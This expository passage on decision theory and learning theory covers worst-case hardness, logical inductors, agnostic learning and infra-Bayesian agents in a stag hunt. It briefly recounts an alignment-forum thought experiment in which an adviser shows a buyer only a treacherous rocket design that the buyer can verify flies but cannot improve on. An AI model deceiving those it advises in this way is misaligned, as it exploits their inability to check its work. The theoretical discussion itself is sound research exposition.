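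The hardness proofs also rule out less than they seem to, because they concern only the worst cases. Kosoy and Pathak's results are all consistent with a planner that finds a good plan for 999 of every 1,000 problems it is given. Mathematicians find proofs even though Gödel's question about short proofs is NP-hard, and engineers train neural networks even though finding the best one is NP-hard. A theorem would constrain such systems only if it showed that typical problems are hard, or that even approximate answers are hard to find.

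This defence is weaker when an opponent chooses the problems, because good performance on typical problems doesn't protect an agent from someone who can easily produce hard ones. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps by the schoolbook method. When Aaronson wrote in 2011, the fastest known way to factor an n-digit number took about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, and much of the cryptography on the internet relied on this gap. An opponent can therefore multiply two large primes and ask the agent to factor the product, which is hard for anyone who doesn't already know the primes.

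### Reasoners of equal strength

A thought experiment from an alignment forum describes such an opponent. In it, a rocket design is a string of binary digits, and the rocket flies only if a scrambling function turns the string into one that starts with 100 zeros. Finding a design by trial and error would take about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) attempts. An adviser knows two designs that fly, one safe and one treacherous, and shows the buyer only the treacherous one. The buyer can check that it flies but can't find another, so the buyer builds it.

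The buyer is vulnerable because the adviser knows something the buyer can't compute. A logical inductor has a version of this problem even with its own traders, because some of them can trade on facts about computations before its prices reflect them. Its prices eventually reflect those facts, but only because the inductor computes for longer than the traders do.

Two logical inductors can't each resist every trader that runs in time polynomial in the other's running time. If they did, each one's running time would have to exceed the square of the other's on all but finitely many days, which is impossible. An inductor's guarantees therefore don't cover a copy of itself. Each copy might stay near 50% on what the other will do, just as an inductor does for some sentences about its own prices.

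This could matter a great deal for AI agents, which may often meet others that run the same or similar software. The same difficulty arises in ordinary learning theory as the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak note that the recent progress on that problem uses reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device.

The usual way to do without realizability is *agnostic* learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and tries to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak argue that this seldom works beyond simple prediction. Even for labeling examples, agnostic learning can be intractable where the realizable version is easy. In their account of bandits, regret grows as the square root of the number of strategies in the class. With 2⁵⁰ strategies and regret of √(2⁵⁰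 · T) over T rounds, the average regret per round wouldn't fall below 1 until T passed about 10¹⁵.

Partial hypotheses avoid part of the problem because Alice, an infra-Bayesian learner, needs only a true statement about what her opponent Bob might do, not a full model of him. The regret bounds for robust bandits put no limit on the adversary's computing power, so unlike a logical inductor, Alice doesn't have to out-compute Bob. He may be far more intelligent than Alice, or run a copy of her program to predict every move, and she still earns nearly what her hypothesis guarantees as long as his behaviour stays within it.

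An infra-Bayesian learner's benchmark is the payoff that a true hypothesis guarantees, so a less specific hypothesis can lower it. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it. A stag is worth 4 to each of them if they hunt it together, but anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing. The hypothesis "Bob may do anything" is certainly true, but it guarantees Alice only 3, from hunting hares. To guarantee more by hunting stags, Alice needs a true hypothesis under which Bob joins her more than three quarters of the time. If he joins her at least nine times in ten under that hypothesis, it guarantees her an average of 3.6.

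An optimistic learner might reach the better outcome. IUCB, for example, acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data haven't ruled out. If Alice and Bob both learn this way and both start with the hypothesis that the other will always join a stag hunt, they will both hunt stags and keep doing so, because nothing they see contradicts the hypothesis. But if Bob's hypotheses don't include this one, Bob will hunt hares, and Alice will lose a few rounds before doing the same. The regret theorems cover both cases, since Alice earns about as much as the true hypothesis guarantees in each. They don't show that two such learners will generally end up cooperating.

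The lower benchmark doesn't always require much computation. In the stag hunt, Alice has only two options to compare. For games with several steps and a manageable number of states, Tian and colleagues' learner guarantees nearly the worst-case value in polynomial time, without seeing the opponent's moves. More informative hypotheses can guarantee a higher value, but if they link the opponent's choices in different states, finding the best plan is often NP-hard.
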